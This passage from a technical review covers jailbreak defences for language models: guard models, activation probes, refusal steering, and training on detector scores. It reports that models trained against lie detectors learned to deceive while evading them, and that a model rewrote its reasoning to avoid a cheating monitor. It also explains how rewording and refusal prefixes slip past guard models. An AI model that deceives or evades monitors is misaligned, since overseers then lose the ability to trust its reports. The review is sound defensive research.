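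All seven detectors caught refused requests more often than answered ones in all three wordings. Ordinary recall doesn't show this gap because it combines the two groups. Llama Guard 3 flagged about 77% of the directly worded requests overall, but it flagged 83% of those that Gemma refused and only 35% of the 71 that Gemma answered.

Two results count against the explanation that Gemma answers the milder requests and detectors rightly give those lower scores. For the four guard models together, the ratio is above 1 in all eight categories of harm, ranging from 1.13 to 1.88. The test on 344 requests also compares direct, blunt and indirect versions of the same request, so severity stays fixed as long as the rewriting preserved the meaning. Two people checked 100 sets of versions and judged that the meaning was preserved in 97% and 100% of them. They were much less reliable at telling direct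 from blunt wording, so the contrast between indirect wording and the other two is better supported than the contrast between direct and blunt.

The ratios understate how much the threshold affects the number of missed requests. With a threshold that gave a false positive rate of 10%, WildGuard missed 39 of the 344 requests instead of 177. That rate is far too high for blocking, but the first stage of Anthropic's earlier cascade passed about 10% of traffic to the next stage. A cascade could therefore send most of these requests to a second detector, which would still have to recognise them. At the same false positive rate, the other detectors missed between 85 requests (Qwen3Guard) and 272 (Llama Guard 3).

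The results were similar for a second protected model, Qwen3-32B. It answered 482 of the indirect requests, and the best guard model missed 195 of the 470 requests that were answered because of their softer wording.

These requests were all single messages in English. *Alignment Is Local* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen and found a similar result in longer conversations. A guardrail cut the success rate of harmful single requests to GPT-5.6 Sol from 40.1% to 14.5%. When the request built up over four turns, the success rate rose by about 20 percentage points for all three models tested. This would fit a defence that responds mainly to explicitly stated harmful intent.

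### Adding a second detector

Karne also tried all 21 pairs of detectors, flagging a request whenever either detector in the pair did. The best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 108 of the 344 requests but flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. At that rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed only 116. When Karne held the pair to 1%, it missed 163, more than the 153 that gpt-oss-safeguard missed alone. All seven detectors together missed 184.

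Karne attributes this to the detectors missing the same requests, but the shared limit on false alarms seems to matter at least as much. To keep the pair's combined false alarm rate within 1%, each detector needs a stricter threshold, which sharply lowers its recall. WildGuard alone missed 177 requests at a 1% false alarm rate and 221 at 0.5%. If the best pair's misses had been independent, the pair would still have missed about 149 requests, hardly fewer than the better detector alone. It actually missed 163, which corresponds to a failure correlation of only about 0.2.

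The attention probe and gpt-oss-safeguard missed 201 of the same requests, almost exactly the 203 expected by chance. The pair did worse than gpt-oss-safeguard alone because the probe was much weaker on these requests. Among the requests that Gemma answers, then, the detectors' misses are not strongly correlated with each other. Each detector's misses overlap more with Gemma's failures to refuse.

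Averaging two detectors' scores worked somewhat better. Only one pair beat the best single detector, with 133 misses, but some weaker pairs missed fewer requests than either detector did alone. For example, Qwen3Guard missed 245 requests and the linear probe missed 270, while their average missed 225.

### Separate readings of harm and refusal

When a model answers a harmful request, its activations may still encode that the request is harmful. If so, a detector could use that signal when refusal fails. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence of such a signal by comparing activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the fixed text between the request and the answer.

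When the model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request were closer to those for other harmful requests, but at a later point they were closer to those for requests it accepts. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. The activations at the first point therefore seem to reflect whether the model classes the request as harmful, and those at the later point whether it will refuse.

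Zhao and colleagues then took the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests as a "harmfulness direction", and built a refusal direction in a similar way. They gave the model harmless requests, asked whether each request could cause harm, and steered the model by adding one of these directions to its activations as it ran. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

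This shows that the two directions have different effects, but it is weaker evidence that refusal steering does not change the model's judgement of harm. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers explained that the refusal direction mostly pushes the model towards refusal words. "No" is such a word, so the steering could produce it whatever the model's judgement of harm.

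Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal high, which suggested that a detector reading the harm signal might catch attacks that refusal training misses. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also barely changed its harm signal. Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard to use that signal. On one model, it correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks based on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

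Later results give less reason to hope that detectors will catch what refusal training misses. *HARC* (2026) compared how three known jailbreaks changed a model's harm and refusal signals while it read the prompt. The first lowered only the refusal signal, the second lowered the harm signal and raised the refusal signal, and the third lowered both, making its prompts look much like harmless ones. A detector that reads harm from the prompt has a clear advantage only against the first. But with the first two, both signals were strong once the model had started to answer. This was too late for the model to change course, but a detector that can interrupt an answer could still use the signals.

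Karne found that ordinary rewording lowers the harm signal as well. The signal, measured in standard deviations of harmless traffic, averaged +3.1 for indirect requests that Gemma refused and +1.2 for those it answered. Latent Guard's threshold was +2.1. Across the 344 requests, the signal fell by an average of 3.8 standard deviations from the blunt version to the softer one that Gemma answered.

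In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) ran a broader test on 15 open models and 2,248 reworded requests. They treated each model's refusals as a detector and tested whether detectors that read its activations caught more harmful requests at the same false positive rate. The models typically refused 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. Latent Guard caught 23% of the harmful requests when it used activations from the end of the request, and 44% when it used those from just before the answer.

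The second figure looks like an improvement on refusal, but the reading mostly follows the model's own decision. Mishra and colleagues showed this with requests on which two models, A and B, disagree, so that one refuses and the other answers. Let π_A be the probability that A's score is higher for a request that A refused than for one that A answered, and define π_B in the same way for B. The test statistic is

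Π = π_A + π_B − 1

The two models' scores would rank these requests alike if they reflected only the request, and Π would be 0. Π rises as each score more closely follows its own model's decision. Π was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the answer. The model's own probability of opening with a refusal gave a Π of 0.45.

The reading that was largely independent of refusal caught less than refusal did. The other reading caught more, but it was not independent, and part of its apparent gain was an artefact because the study recognised refusals by stock phrases. In an audit of 135 harmful requests that this method counted as answered, only 13 replies gave harmful help. Llama Guard 3 beat the original Latent Guard on all 15 models, contrary to the earlier finding that the two were about equal.

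Simple probes of this kind are therefore a poor independent check on refusal, even if models do represent harm separately. More training data helped with requests surrounded by persuasive arguments. Probes trained on 2,000 examples of each class stayed accurate on these requests and, in all 15 models, beat text classifiers trained on the same examples. Mishra and colleagues tested only simple probes that read one position in the prompt, so their results don't cover probes that monitor the answer as the model generates it.

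### Steering a guard model towards blunt wording

To test whether explicit wording itself drives a detector's verdict, Karne steered Qwen3Guard. For half the requests, Karne measured how the guard's activations changed on average between the indirect and blunt versions. For the other half, Karne left the indirect text as it was and added that change to the guard's activations:

*h*′ = *h* + α*se*

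Here *h* is the original activations, *e* is the direction of the average change, *s* is the size of that change and α is the strength of the push. Setting α to 1 imitates the full move from indirect to blunt wording. The table shows the share that Qwen3Guard flagged among the indirect requests that Gemma answers.

| Direction added | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect to blunt, harmful requests | 26% | 57% | 91% | 100% |
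| The same, with the guard's harm direction removed | 26% | 40% | 57% | 85% |
| Indirect to blunt, harmless requests | 26% | 47% | 70% | 96% |
| Random direction of equal size | 26% | 28% | 28% | 26% |

The third row is the most informative. Karne computed that direction from indirect and blunt versions of harmless chat prompts, so it contains nothing about harmful content, yet it made the guard flag almost every request. Bluntness alone can apparently push the guard's verdict towards "unsafe". The second row is harder to interpret because removing one direction doesn't remove everything the guard represents about harm. Karne tested only one guard model and presents the experiment as consistent with the explanation, not as proof.

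### Training on every wording under both labels

Training data can teach a detector to stop relying on wording. Karne fine-tuned versions of Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested them on the other 197, resetting the threshold for each version to give a 1% false positive rate. The versions differ mainly in which wordings appear under which label in the training data. In the table, "Alarming words" refers to a test of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process. The last column shows average recall on 24 sets of harmful requests that the guard was not trained on.

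| Training data | Recall on answered requests | Harmless indirect prompts flagged | Harmless prompts with alarming words flagged | Recall on other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
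| The same, plus ordinary hard negatives | 91% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Both in three wordings, plus matched harmless requests and a penalty | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

Training on harmful requests in all three wordings almost closed the gap, but the guard then treated indirect wording itself as a sign of harm and flagged 16.1% of harmless indirect prompts. Adding harmless prompts in the same three wordings removed most of those false alarms and left recall on answered requests at 89%. With its threshold loosened to a 10% false positive rate, the original guard caught only 68% of those requests.

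The guard still flagged harmless prompts that contained alarming words. The usual remedy is to train on hard negatives, which are harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. Karne added 1,350 from a public benchmark for over-refusal, but they barely reduced these false alarms and erased the whole improvement on the other test sets. Recall on harmful requests framed with persuasive arguments fell from 36% to 3.5%. These hard negatives mostly use indirect language about sensitive subjects, as persuasive attacks do, so the guard learned to treat that style as safe.

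The last row uses harmless requests with alarming words, each written in all three wordings, so that neither the vocabulary nor the style belongs to one label. Karne also changed the training loss for each example to

*L* = −ln *p*(correct label) + *D*(new verdict, old verdict)

where *D* measures how far the guard's probabilities for its possible verdicts have moved from those of the original guard. It applies only to harmless examples, so the guard can raise its scores for harmful requests but pays a penalty for raising them on harmless ones. This halved the false alarms on alarming words, at the price of recall on persuasive requests, which fell from 36% to 23%.

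Llama Guard 3 improved similarly, from catching 5% of answered requests to catching about 90%. Its side effects were worse. Even with the penalty, it flagged 13.3% of harmless prompts with alarming words, up from 1.6% before training. A developer would have to decide whether that false-alarm rate is acceptable for its users. Karne did not retrain any probe, so the recipe's effect on detectors that read activations is unknown.

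### Refusal wording as a sign of safety

Guard models that read answers can pick up a different shortcut from their training data. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examines two widely used datasets of labelled answers. In one of them, WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests are labelled "unharmful". In the other, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled "harmful". This pattern may arise because dataset builders often collect safe answers from models that refuse and harmful answers from models without safety training. A guard trained on such data can learn to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety, even when harmful content comes with it.

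To test this, Feng and colleagues added a one-sentence refusal to harmful answers and changed nothing else. At least one of three such sentences, placed at the start, changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless for 37.7% of the harmful answers in one test set. Three control sentences without a refusal did so for 0.7%. The effect also appeared in guards whose training data is not public, such as Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, and was generally stronger in smaller versions of a guard.

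Two guards trained on data from the Aegis 2.0 dataset were hardly affected. That dataset includes 5,200 added safe answers that do more than refuse, for example by explaining a danger or suggesting an alternative. The comparison is between different guards, so the data may not be the only cause, but the result is consistent with Karne's experiments, in which a style that appeared under only one label became a shortcut for predicting that label.

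Feng and colleagues also weakened the shortcut after training. In each of seven guard models, they switched off the components that contributed most to it, between 0.7% and 8.6% of those they considered. The average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The guards still recognised 96.9% of genuine refusals, down from 98.9%, so the shortcut seems partly separable from the ability to recognise a refusal.

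This matters when the two defences are combined, because refusal training shapes the text that an answer detector reads. A model may open with a refusal and then provide the harmful content anyway. The refusal training has then failed, and the opening refusal makes a guard with this shortcut more likely to miss the harmful content. Safe completions often mix declining with help, so they could make the problem more common, though Feng and colleagues did not test them.

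### Why Anthropic's detectors complemented each other

Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a text classifier together stopped far more attacks than either did alone, which seems to contradict Karne's results on pairs. The way Cunningham's team counted successes can't explain the difference, because they filtered out refusals and graded the remaining answers for harm. They also set a stricter limit on false alarms, at 0.1% of harmless chats. They chose the weights for each pair on the same data they tested it on, which inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

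One difference is that Anthropic's detectors read whole exchanges, while Karne's never read the answer. This matters because an indirect request can lead to an answer that gives the details explicitly. The signals that *HARC* found returning during the answer would also help a probe that reads it. Bayoumi and colleagues found that checking the answer stopped more attacks than adding a second defence on the request. However, the refusal-cue results suggest that reading the answer helps only if the detector judges its content rather than its phrasing.

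Anthropic's detectors also cover only weapons, a narrow field where harmful requests may be easier to recognise. Karne's requests range from fraud to hate speech and misinformation, so they don't show whether a narrow field is easier. Karne also left out 29 requests, mostly about biology, that the model used for rewriting declined. Subject matter alone probably isn't enough, though, because in the violence and weapons category the four guard models together caught refused requests 1.84 times as often as answered ones, one of the highest ratios of any category.

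Training data is the difference best supported by evidence. Anthropic's training data included paraphrases and known jailbreaks. Karne tested general-purpose guard models as their developers released them, and trained the probes on 3,000 general examples. When Karne changed only the training data of one guard, recall on answered requests rose from 24% to 89%, even though the guard still read only the request.

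Better training could also explain why pairing a probe with a text classifier worked for Anthropic. Its probe was almost as good as the larger text classifier, so each could correct many of the other's mistakes. In Karne's tests, the attention probe's misses were close to independent of gpt-oss-safeguard's, but the probe was too weak on answered requests to justify its share of the false alarms. The two studies' results may differ more because of how good the detectors were than because of whether probes and text classifiers fail independently.

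A first test would take little work, because Karne has kept Gemma's answers and offers them on request. Another researcher could run the same guard models on the requests and answers together and count how many of the 344 misses they then catch.

A fuller test would vary the three differences separately, using one protected model and requests in all three wordings, some about weapons and some about other harms. Researchers would train both a probe and a text classifier twice, once on general safety data and once on attacks plus harmful and harmless examples in every wording. They would then run each detector on requests alone and on whole exchanges, and compare each pair of detectors with the better of the two at the same false positive rate.

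If reading the answer matters most, the generally trained detectors should catch indirect requests once they have the whole exchange. If training matters more, the specially trained detectors should catch them from the request alone. If Anthropic's result is explained by its narrow subject, general training should be enough for weapons but not for other subjects. The researchers would also need people to devise new attacks on each version, because a fixed set of rewordings favours detectors trained on similar ones.

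## Training detection and refusal into the same model

When a detector fires, the system usually blocks the answer or passes the case to another check. It can also intervene inside the protected model to strengthen the model's own refusal. The detector and the refusal then use activations that the model has already computed, so combining them adds very little computation. This might also make false alarms less harmful, because a model pushed towards refusing may still answer a plainly innocent request. But two defences that rely on the same activations may fail together.

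### Strengthening the refusal when a detector fires

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, built a defence of this kind. Their main test model was Falcon-Mamba-7B, an open model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention, the mechanism in most language models. The defence has four steps:

1. The developer takes the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Scaled to a length of 1, this is the refusal direction *û*.
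2. The developer trains a linear probe to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Some prompts of both kinds come wrapped in jailbreak templates, so the probe can't succeed just by recognising a template. Without wrapped harmless examples, the probe fired on 78% of harmless prompts that carried a template. With them, it fired on none.
3. In use, the probe scores each prompt once, before the answer begins. If the probability of harm is below a threshold, the model runs as usual.
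4. If the probability is above the threshold, the system adds the refusal direction to the model's activations at every token of the answer:

*y*′ₜ = *y*ₜ + α*û*

Here *y*ₜ is a layer's output at token *t*, and α is the strength of the push. If α is too small, the attack still works, and if it is too large, the answer becomes repetitive. The developer has to tune α for each model.

The refusal direction differs from the probe's weights, which separate harmful from harmless prompts well but don't make the model refuse when added to the activations. The refusal direction's effect also depends on where the developer measures it. Each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers read. A direction measured in a layer's output before this addition produced refusals, while one measured in the running total produced broken text at the strengths Bosco and Srinivasan compared.

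The probe classifies each prompt only once because the tokens that follow a harmful prompt also tend to score as harmful. Checking every token would repeatedly flag harm and move the whole answer towards refusal.

Prefix injection is a common jailbreak that pushes the model to begin its answer as though it had already agreed. In three runs covering 600 prompts, the defence cut the attack's success rate from 98.2% to 3.3%. In a single run with other attacks, the success rate fell from 87.0% to 16.5% for requests framed by a fictional story, and from 81.5% to 30.0% for prompts that had the model play a character.

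The probe mainly served to protect harmless requests from refusal. The undefended model refused 12.0% of a set of harmless prompts worded to sound harmful. Steering every answer towards refusal raised that to 86.0%, whereas steering only when the probe flagged a prompt left it at 12.0%. This comparison favours the defence, because the probe's training data included prompts from the same source. On a harder set of harmless prompts, the probe wrongly flagged 21%, and refusals rose from 32.5% to 46.3%.

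### Does steering add anything to the detector?

Bosco and Srinivasan also tried a simpler system, in which the same probe triggered a stock refusal message. It stopped the attacks just as well and refused 47.5% of the harder harmless prompts, compared with 46.3% with steering. The steered model refused 94% of the harmless prompts that the probe flagged, so steering rarely corrected a false alarm. They conclude that steering adds no protection of its own and present it mainly as evidence about how models represent refusal.

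Steering also has weaknesses that a stock refusal doesn't. The results above come from answers of at most 64 tokens. At 256 tokens, the same steering strength let through 17.5% of prefix-injection attacks, and only 10.5% of the answers were coherent. Weaker steering kept the answers coherent but did nothing to stop the attack, and no strength tested achieved both at this length.

When the model played a character, the steered answers often began with a disclaimer and then gave the harmful help. Of 200 answers, 169 opened with a refusal phrase, and 28 visibly drifted back into compliance. Such answers could also mislead guard models that use the refusal-wording shortcut Feng and colleagues found. On Mistral-7B, steering raised the success rate of role-play attacks from 63.5% to 78.0%.

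Gated steering also requires a model that has already learned to refuse, because it can only strengthen existing refusal. In Codestral-Mamba, a coding model with little safety training, a probe could recognise harmful prompts almost perfectly from the model's internal representations. But however strongly Bosco and Srinivasan steered the model along the refusal direction, its text became incoherent before it refused anything. A detector that can block answers by itself would still protect such a model.

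The easiest part of this defence to attack is the probe that triggers steering. An early version averaged its scores over the prompt, and an attack designed to lower that average stopped the probe from firing at all, raising attack success from 6.7% to 95.0%. Giving more weight to the highest-scoring tokens restored detection, much as it did in Google's probes for long prompts. On Mistral, an attack designed against the whole defence raised attack success from 3.7% to 15.3%, but the same attack succeeded only 2.3% of the time when steering was always on. The attack had weakened the detector's signal without overcoming the steering, so a second detector could help more than a better way of steering.

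Developers who change models often could protect a new model with a detector transferred from an old one while they collect enough data to train a probe properly. Bosco and Srinivasan rotated a direction found in Llama to fit Falcon-Mamba's activations and used it to detect harmful prompts. When only a few labelled prompts were available for Falcon-Mamba, the transferred direction caught 74.2% of harmful prompts in a category it had no examples of, compared with 62.8% for a direction trained from those labels alone, both at a 5% false positive rate.

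### Blocking a prompt from refusal-related activations

A system can also read refusal-related activations without altering them. *AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026) describes a classifier that scores each prompt from the protected model's activations and rejects the prompt if the score is too high.

The classifier uses two kinds of signal. The first is how far the activations at the last token point along the refusal direction, measured once per layer. The second is a set of scores from support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers that can draw curved boundaries between harmful and harmless examples. Goren and colleagues train one SVM for each of eight token positions in every layer and keep the most accurate. For a model with 32 layers, they take 32 refusal measurements and keep 16 of 256 SVMs. A random forest of 50 small decision trees combines the measurements and SVM scores into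 one score.

To choose the threshold, they maximise

*F*ᵦ = (1 + β²)*PR* / (β²*P* + *R*), with β = 0.2

where *P* is the share of flags that are correct and *R* is recall. The small β favours correct flags over high recall. If 99% of flags are correct and recall is 80%, the score is 0.98. If 90% are correct and recall is 99%, it is only 0.90, so the procedure would choose the first threshold even though it misses 20% of harmful prompts.

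The refusal direction contributes little on its own in the ablation tests, which remove one signal at a time. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. MalwareGen is a set of requests for malicious code, and PromptInject attacks are meant to override the model's earlier instructions.

| Model and attack | No defence | Refusal direction only | SVMs only | AlignTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
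| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MalwareGen | 91% | 89% | 33% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, PromptInject | 50% | 52% | 46% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MalwareGen | 9% | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PromptInject | 43% | 44% | 20% | 18% |
| Gemma-3-12B, MalwareGen | 24% | 21% | 26% | 10% |
| Gemma-3-12B, PromptInject | 50% | 54% | 37% | 40% |

A detector that reads only the refusal direction mostly repeats the decision the model was already making. This fits the results of Mishra and colleagues, whose SVMs provided most of the extra protection and did about as well on Llama without the refusal direction. On Qwen, however, combining the SVMs with the refusal direction worked far better against MalwareGen than using either alone, so the refusal direction can still be useful as one signal among several.

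AlignTree needs no second language model, and it added almost no refusals on four sets of harmless questions. Those sets cover everyday reasoning and school science, though, so they are weak evidence of how it handles harmless questions on sensitive subjects. A new classifier also has to be built for each model, and Goren and colleagues say it depends heavily on how well the model's original safety training worked.

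### Using detector scores while the model writes

Cunningham and colleagues end their paper on Constitutional Classifiers++ with two brief proposals for integrating the detector more closely with the model. The first is to use the detector's signal as the model generates each word, before there is a finished answer to block.

A language model gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one. One way to carry out the proposal would be to lower the probability of tokens that the detector scores as harmful:

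*p*′(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) × exp(−λ*s*(*x*))

Here *p*(*x*) is the model's probability for token *x*, *s*(*x*) is the detector's harm score and λ sets the weight given to that score. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 60% and another 40%, and the detector scores them 0.9 and 0.1. With λ = 3, the probabilities become 12% and 88%. The model is then likely to choose the safer token, without an interruption the user would notice.

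Comparing possible tokens would lose some of a probe's computational advantage, because the probe can read the activations for a token only after the model has processed it. Comparing ten tokens would take ten times as much processing at that step. A developer could save computation by making the comparison only when the running score starts to rise.

Goren and colleagues describe two earlier methods that adjust an answer in progress. One, from Dong and colleagues in 2025, checks every generated token and steers the model towards a harmless answer when it detects harm. The other, RAIN, lets a model go back and rewrite part of an answer after detecting harm. The gated steering described above also uses a detector's score to change the answer, but it makes the decision before the model generates the first token.

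Rewriting has a risk that blocking doesn't. Suppose a jailbroken model writes a harmful answer 90% of the time, and the detector catches 95% of harmful answers and flags no harmless ones. If the system blocks the first answer it flags, harmful content reaches the user in 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5% of cases. If the system keeps generating independent answers until one passes, the share of final answers that are harmful is

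0.045 / (0.045 + 0.10) = 31%

Each new attempt is another chance for the model to produce something harmful that the detector misses. A system that uses detector scores to choose an answer therefore needs a limit on retries and should treat repeated flags as a reason to stop.

### Training the model to stay readable

Cunningham and colleagues also propose training the model to resist requests to disguise its answers, for example as riddles. If the model never disguised its answers, even an exchange classifier's task would be easier.

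Training a model to keep its output readable to a detector could make refusal and detection complement each other. To refuse a harmful request, the model must recognise that it is harmful, which a jailbreak is designed to prevent. To stay readable, it would only need to notice that someone wants it to hide the meaning of technical content. Even if it failed to recognise the danger, it might still write the answer plainly, and the detector could then block it.

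Many people want coded text for good reasons. Programmers ask models to encode data, teachers ask for ciphers, and novelists ask for metaphors. Training the model to refuse all of these requests would add to over-refusal. A narrower rule might have the model include a plain version whenever it encodes instructions, which would be a small inconvenience for programmers but would remove an attacker's disguise. Attackers could still try to jailbreak the model into breaking this rule, as with any other learned behaviour, so developers would need to keep training the detector on disguised text.

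The developer would also have to decide how to grade readability in training. People or fixed rules could check whether the text states its meaning plainly. If the grade came from the detector, the model might learn to write text that gets a low harm score rather than text the detector can read.

### Using a detector's score as a training signal

A developer could use a detector's score in training by rewarding the model for answers that the detector passes. But the model can lower its score either by behaving better or by making bad behaviour harder to detect, and the reward is the same for both. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

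Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested which of the two a model learns. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one that contradicted information the model had been given. They used 5% of the examples to train a probe as a lie detector. For the rest, they simulated reviewers who preferred a lie unless the detector flagged it. A truthful answer had a value of 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. The chance that a reviewer chose the truth was

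*P*(truth) = exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(*v*))

where *v* is the value of the lie. An undetected lie beat the truth about 73% of the time. For a detected lie, these values give about 12%, although the paper puts it at 5%.

A short calculation shows why the detector's recall matters. If it catches a share *R* of lies, the average value of a lie is

2(1 − *R*) − *R* = 2 − 3*R*

The expected value of a lie is less than 1, the value of the truth, whenever the detector's recall *R* is above one third, so a detector that catches half of all lies would make honesty the better choice. But the calculation assumes that the model can't tell which lies will be caught. If it finds a kind of lie that the detector always misses, each lie of that kind is worth 2, regardless of the detector's original recall.

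The results depended on how much the training method let the model explore. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model tries out its own answers, some models ended up deceiving in more than 85% of cases while evading the detector. Others became honest. Honesty won when the detector's recall was high enough or when training imposed a strong enough penalty for moving away from the original model:

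*J* = reward − β × (distance from the original model)

A larger β leaves the model less room to find unusual answers that fool the detector. DPO trains on a fixed set of better and worse answers and doesn't generate new ones during training, so the model has fewer chances to learn to evade the detector. With DPO, deception stayed below 25% at realistic levels of recall.

The detector influenced training only through the labels on the examples, yet the model could still learn to evade it. Letting reviewers see a detector's alarms while they grade answers can have the same effect. When Cundy and Gleave measured evasion, the detector still read the original model's activations rather than the trained model's, so the trained model must have evaded it by changing what it wrote.

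Cundy and Gleave describe a related result from Baker and colleagues, who penalised a model when its written reasoning showed a plan to cheat. The reasoning changed so that it no longer set off the monitor. Both results concern dishonesty rather than jailbreaks, and Cundy and Gleave used models of at most 8 billion parameters. A model would have the same incentive to evade a detector of dangerous answers, but it is not known how often a large model would learn to do so.

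The usual remedy is to keep the detector out of training. Its flags then remain evidence about what the model does, because training hasn't rewarded the model for avoiding them. However, the developer loses a convenient source of labels. A compromise is to train with one detector and keep another, built from different data, only for monitoring. If flags from the first fall sharply while flags from the second don't, the model has probably learned to evade the first. The second detector stops being useful for this comparison if the developer keeps using its scores to choose between versions of the model, because that also selects for evasion.

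Gated steering and AlignTree avoid this problem. They use the protected model's activations when it runs but don't change its weights, so the model can't adapt to the detector.

### When one defence undoes another

A new round of training can also damage an earlier defence by accident. In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied defences one after another to six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used two methods of safety training, two that make a model forget private information and two that reduce stereotypes. They paired methods with different aims and tested each pair in both orders, for 24 sequences per model and 144 in all.

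They measured the damage as the share of the first defence's benefit that the second one removed:

loss = (risk after both − risk after the first) / (risk before − risk after the first)

On Llama-3.2-1B, safety training with DPO lowered the attack success rate to 46.7%. Training the model to forget private information then raised it to 51.0%, undoing about 23% of the reduction. When the model had received adversarial training instead of DPO, the same forgetting method lowered the rate further, from 29.5% to 25.9%.

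In 57 of the 144 sequences, or about 40%, the second defence achieved its own aim but weakened the first. Safety training came first in 48 sequences and was weakened in 18 of them. These counts are somewhat uncertain because Meng and colleagues trained each sequence only once, and in 26 of the 57 cases the loss was less than a tenth of the original benefit, so it might not appear in a second run.

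Adversarial safety training weakened an earlier fairness defence in all 12 sequences that combined them, removing between 19% and 72% of its benefit. Safety training can therefore weaken other defences as well as be weakened by them. The order of the defences also mattered. On Llama-3.2-1B, applying one forgetting method after DPO safety training removed 31% of the safety training's benefit, but neither defence lost its gain when the order was reversed.

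To look for a cause, Meng and colleagues identified the direction in the activations most closely linked to the first risk in 11 of the sequences, and measured how each defence moved the model along it. The second defence moved the activations in the opposite direction to the first in all eight sequences where protection fell, and in the same direction in the three where it held. The size of the reversal did not reliably predict how much protection was lost. The largest loss, about 70%, occurred with one of the smallest reversals.

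They then added a penalty to the second round of training for any movement that reversed the first round's. In the six conflicts they tried, this removed the whole loss and kept at least 97% of the second defence's benefit. The method requires the developer to save the activations from before and after the first defence, which is easy if planned in advance.

None of the six defences was a detector. A guard model keeps its own weights, so later training of the protected model can't weaken it in this way. A probe can become outdated after any model update, and gated steering may also lose the refusal direction it relies on. Developers who build refusal and detection on the same activations therefore have to retest both after any training, even if it has an unrelated aim such as privacy.

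### Which defences should combine well

In *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a way to predict which pairs of defences will work together. They compared how likely a model was to refuse harmful and harmless requests before and after adding a defence. The two main effects were a safety shift, which makes the model refuse more requests of both kinds, and harmfulness discrimination, which widens the gap between how likely it is to refuse harmful requests and harmless ones.

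Suppose a model refuses 40% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. A safety shift might raise these rates to 70% and 40%, while better discrimination might raise refusals of harmful requests to 70% and leave the rate for harmless ones at 10%. Safety reminders and safety training mostly produced a safety shift. Rewriting the request, or having the model analyse the request's intention first, mostly improved discrimination.

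On this account, combining two defences that both cause a shift should block more attacks but also refuse many more harmless requests. Combining a shift with better discrimination should give a better balance, because better discrimination can reduce the number of harmless requests refused because of the shift. Long and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5, an older open model that reads images and text. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter version on two sets of requests. The harmless requests in the second set are easy to mistake for harmful ones.

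| Defence | Set 1: harmful blocked | Set 1: harmless answered | Set 2: harmful blocked | Set 2: harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 98% | 14% | 97% |
| Safety reminder (shift) | 12% | 96% | 32% | 96% |
| Safety fine-tuning (shift) | 20% | 95% | 50% | 88% |
| Intention analysis (discrimination) | 7% | 98% | 20% | 99% |
| Reminder and fine-tuning | 56% | 93% | 61% | 72% |
| Intention analysis and reminder | 36% | 97% | 51% | 86% |
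| Intention analysis and fine-tuning | 28% | 97% | 43% | 78% |

The prediction about two shifts was correct. Using the reminder and fine-tuning together blocked the most attacks, but the share of harmless requests in the harder set that the model answered fell to 72%. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that over-refusal accumulated in a similar way.

The evidence for mixed pairs is weaker. Intention analysis and the reminder worked well together on the first set. On the second set, the model answered only 86% of harmless requests with both defences, compared with at least 96% with either alone. Adding intention analysis to fine-tuning gave worse results on both measures for that set than fine-tuning alone. With the larger version of LLaVA, the same pair did about as well as fine-tuning alone. A developer can use the two mechanisms to decide which pairs to try first, but still has to test each pair.

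Long and colleagues did not study separate detectors, but their distinction helps explain the results on gated steering. Steering every answer towards refusal is a pure safety shift, and it raised refusals of harmless prompts by 74 percentage points. A detector limits the shift to the prompts it flags. If it wrongly flagged 2% of harmless prompts and steering raised refusals by 74 points among those, over-refusal would rise by only about 1.5 points. The same reasoning supports OpenAI's stricter refusal boundary for higher-risk accounts. The benefit shrinks when harmless requests closely resemble harmful ones. In the harder set that Bosco and Srinivasan used, the detector wrongly flagged 21% of harmless prompts.

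## Detection beside fixed rules and permissions in agents

When a chatbot's defences miss a harmful request, the chatbot produces text that someone still has to read and act on. An agent acts through tools, so a missed detection can lead to a sent email, a payment or a deleted file before anyone has read anything. In a prompt injection, the attack comes through material that the agent reads. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, trace the problem to models that don't reliably separate the instructions they should follow from the data they should only process.

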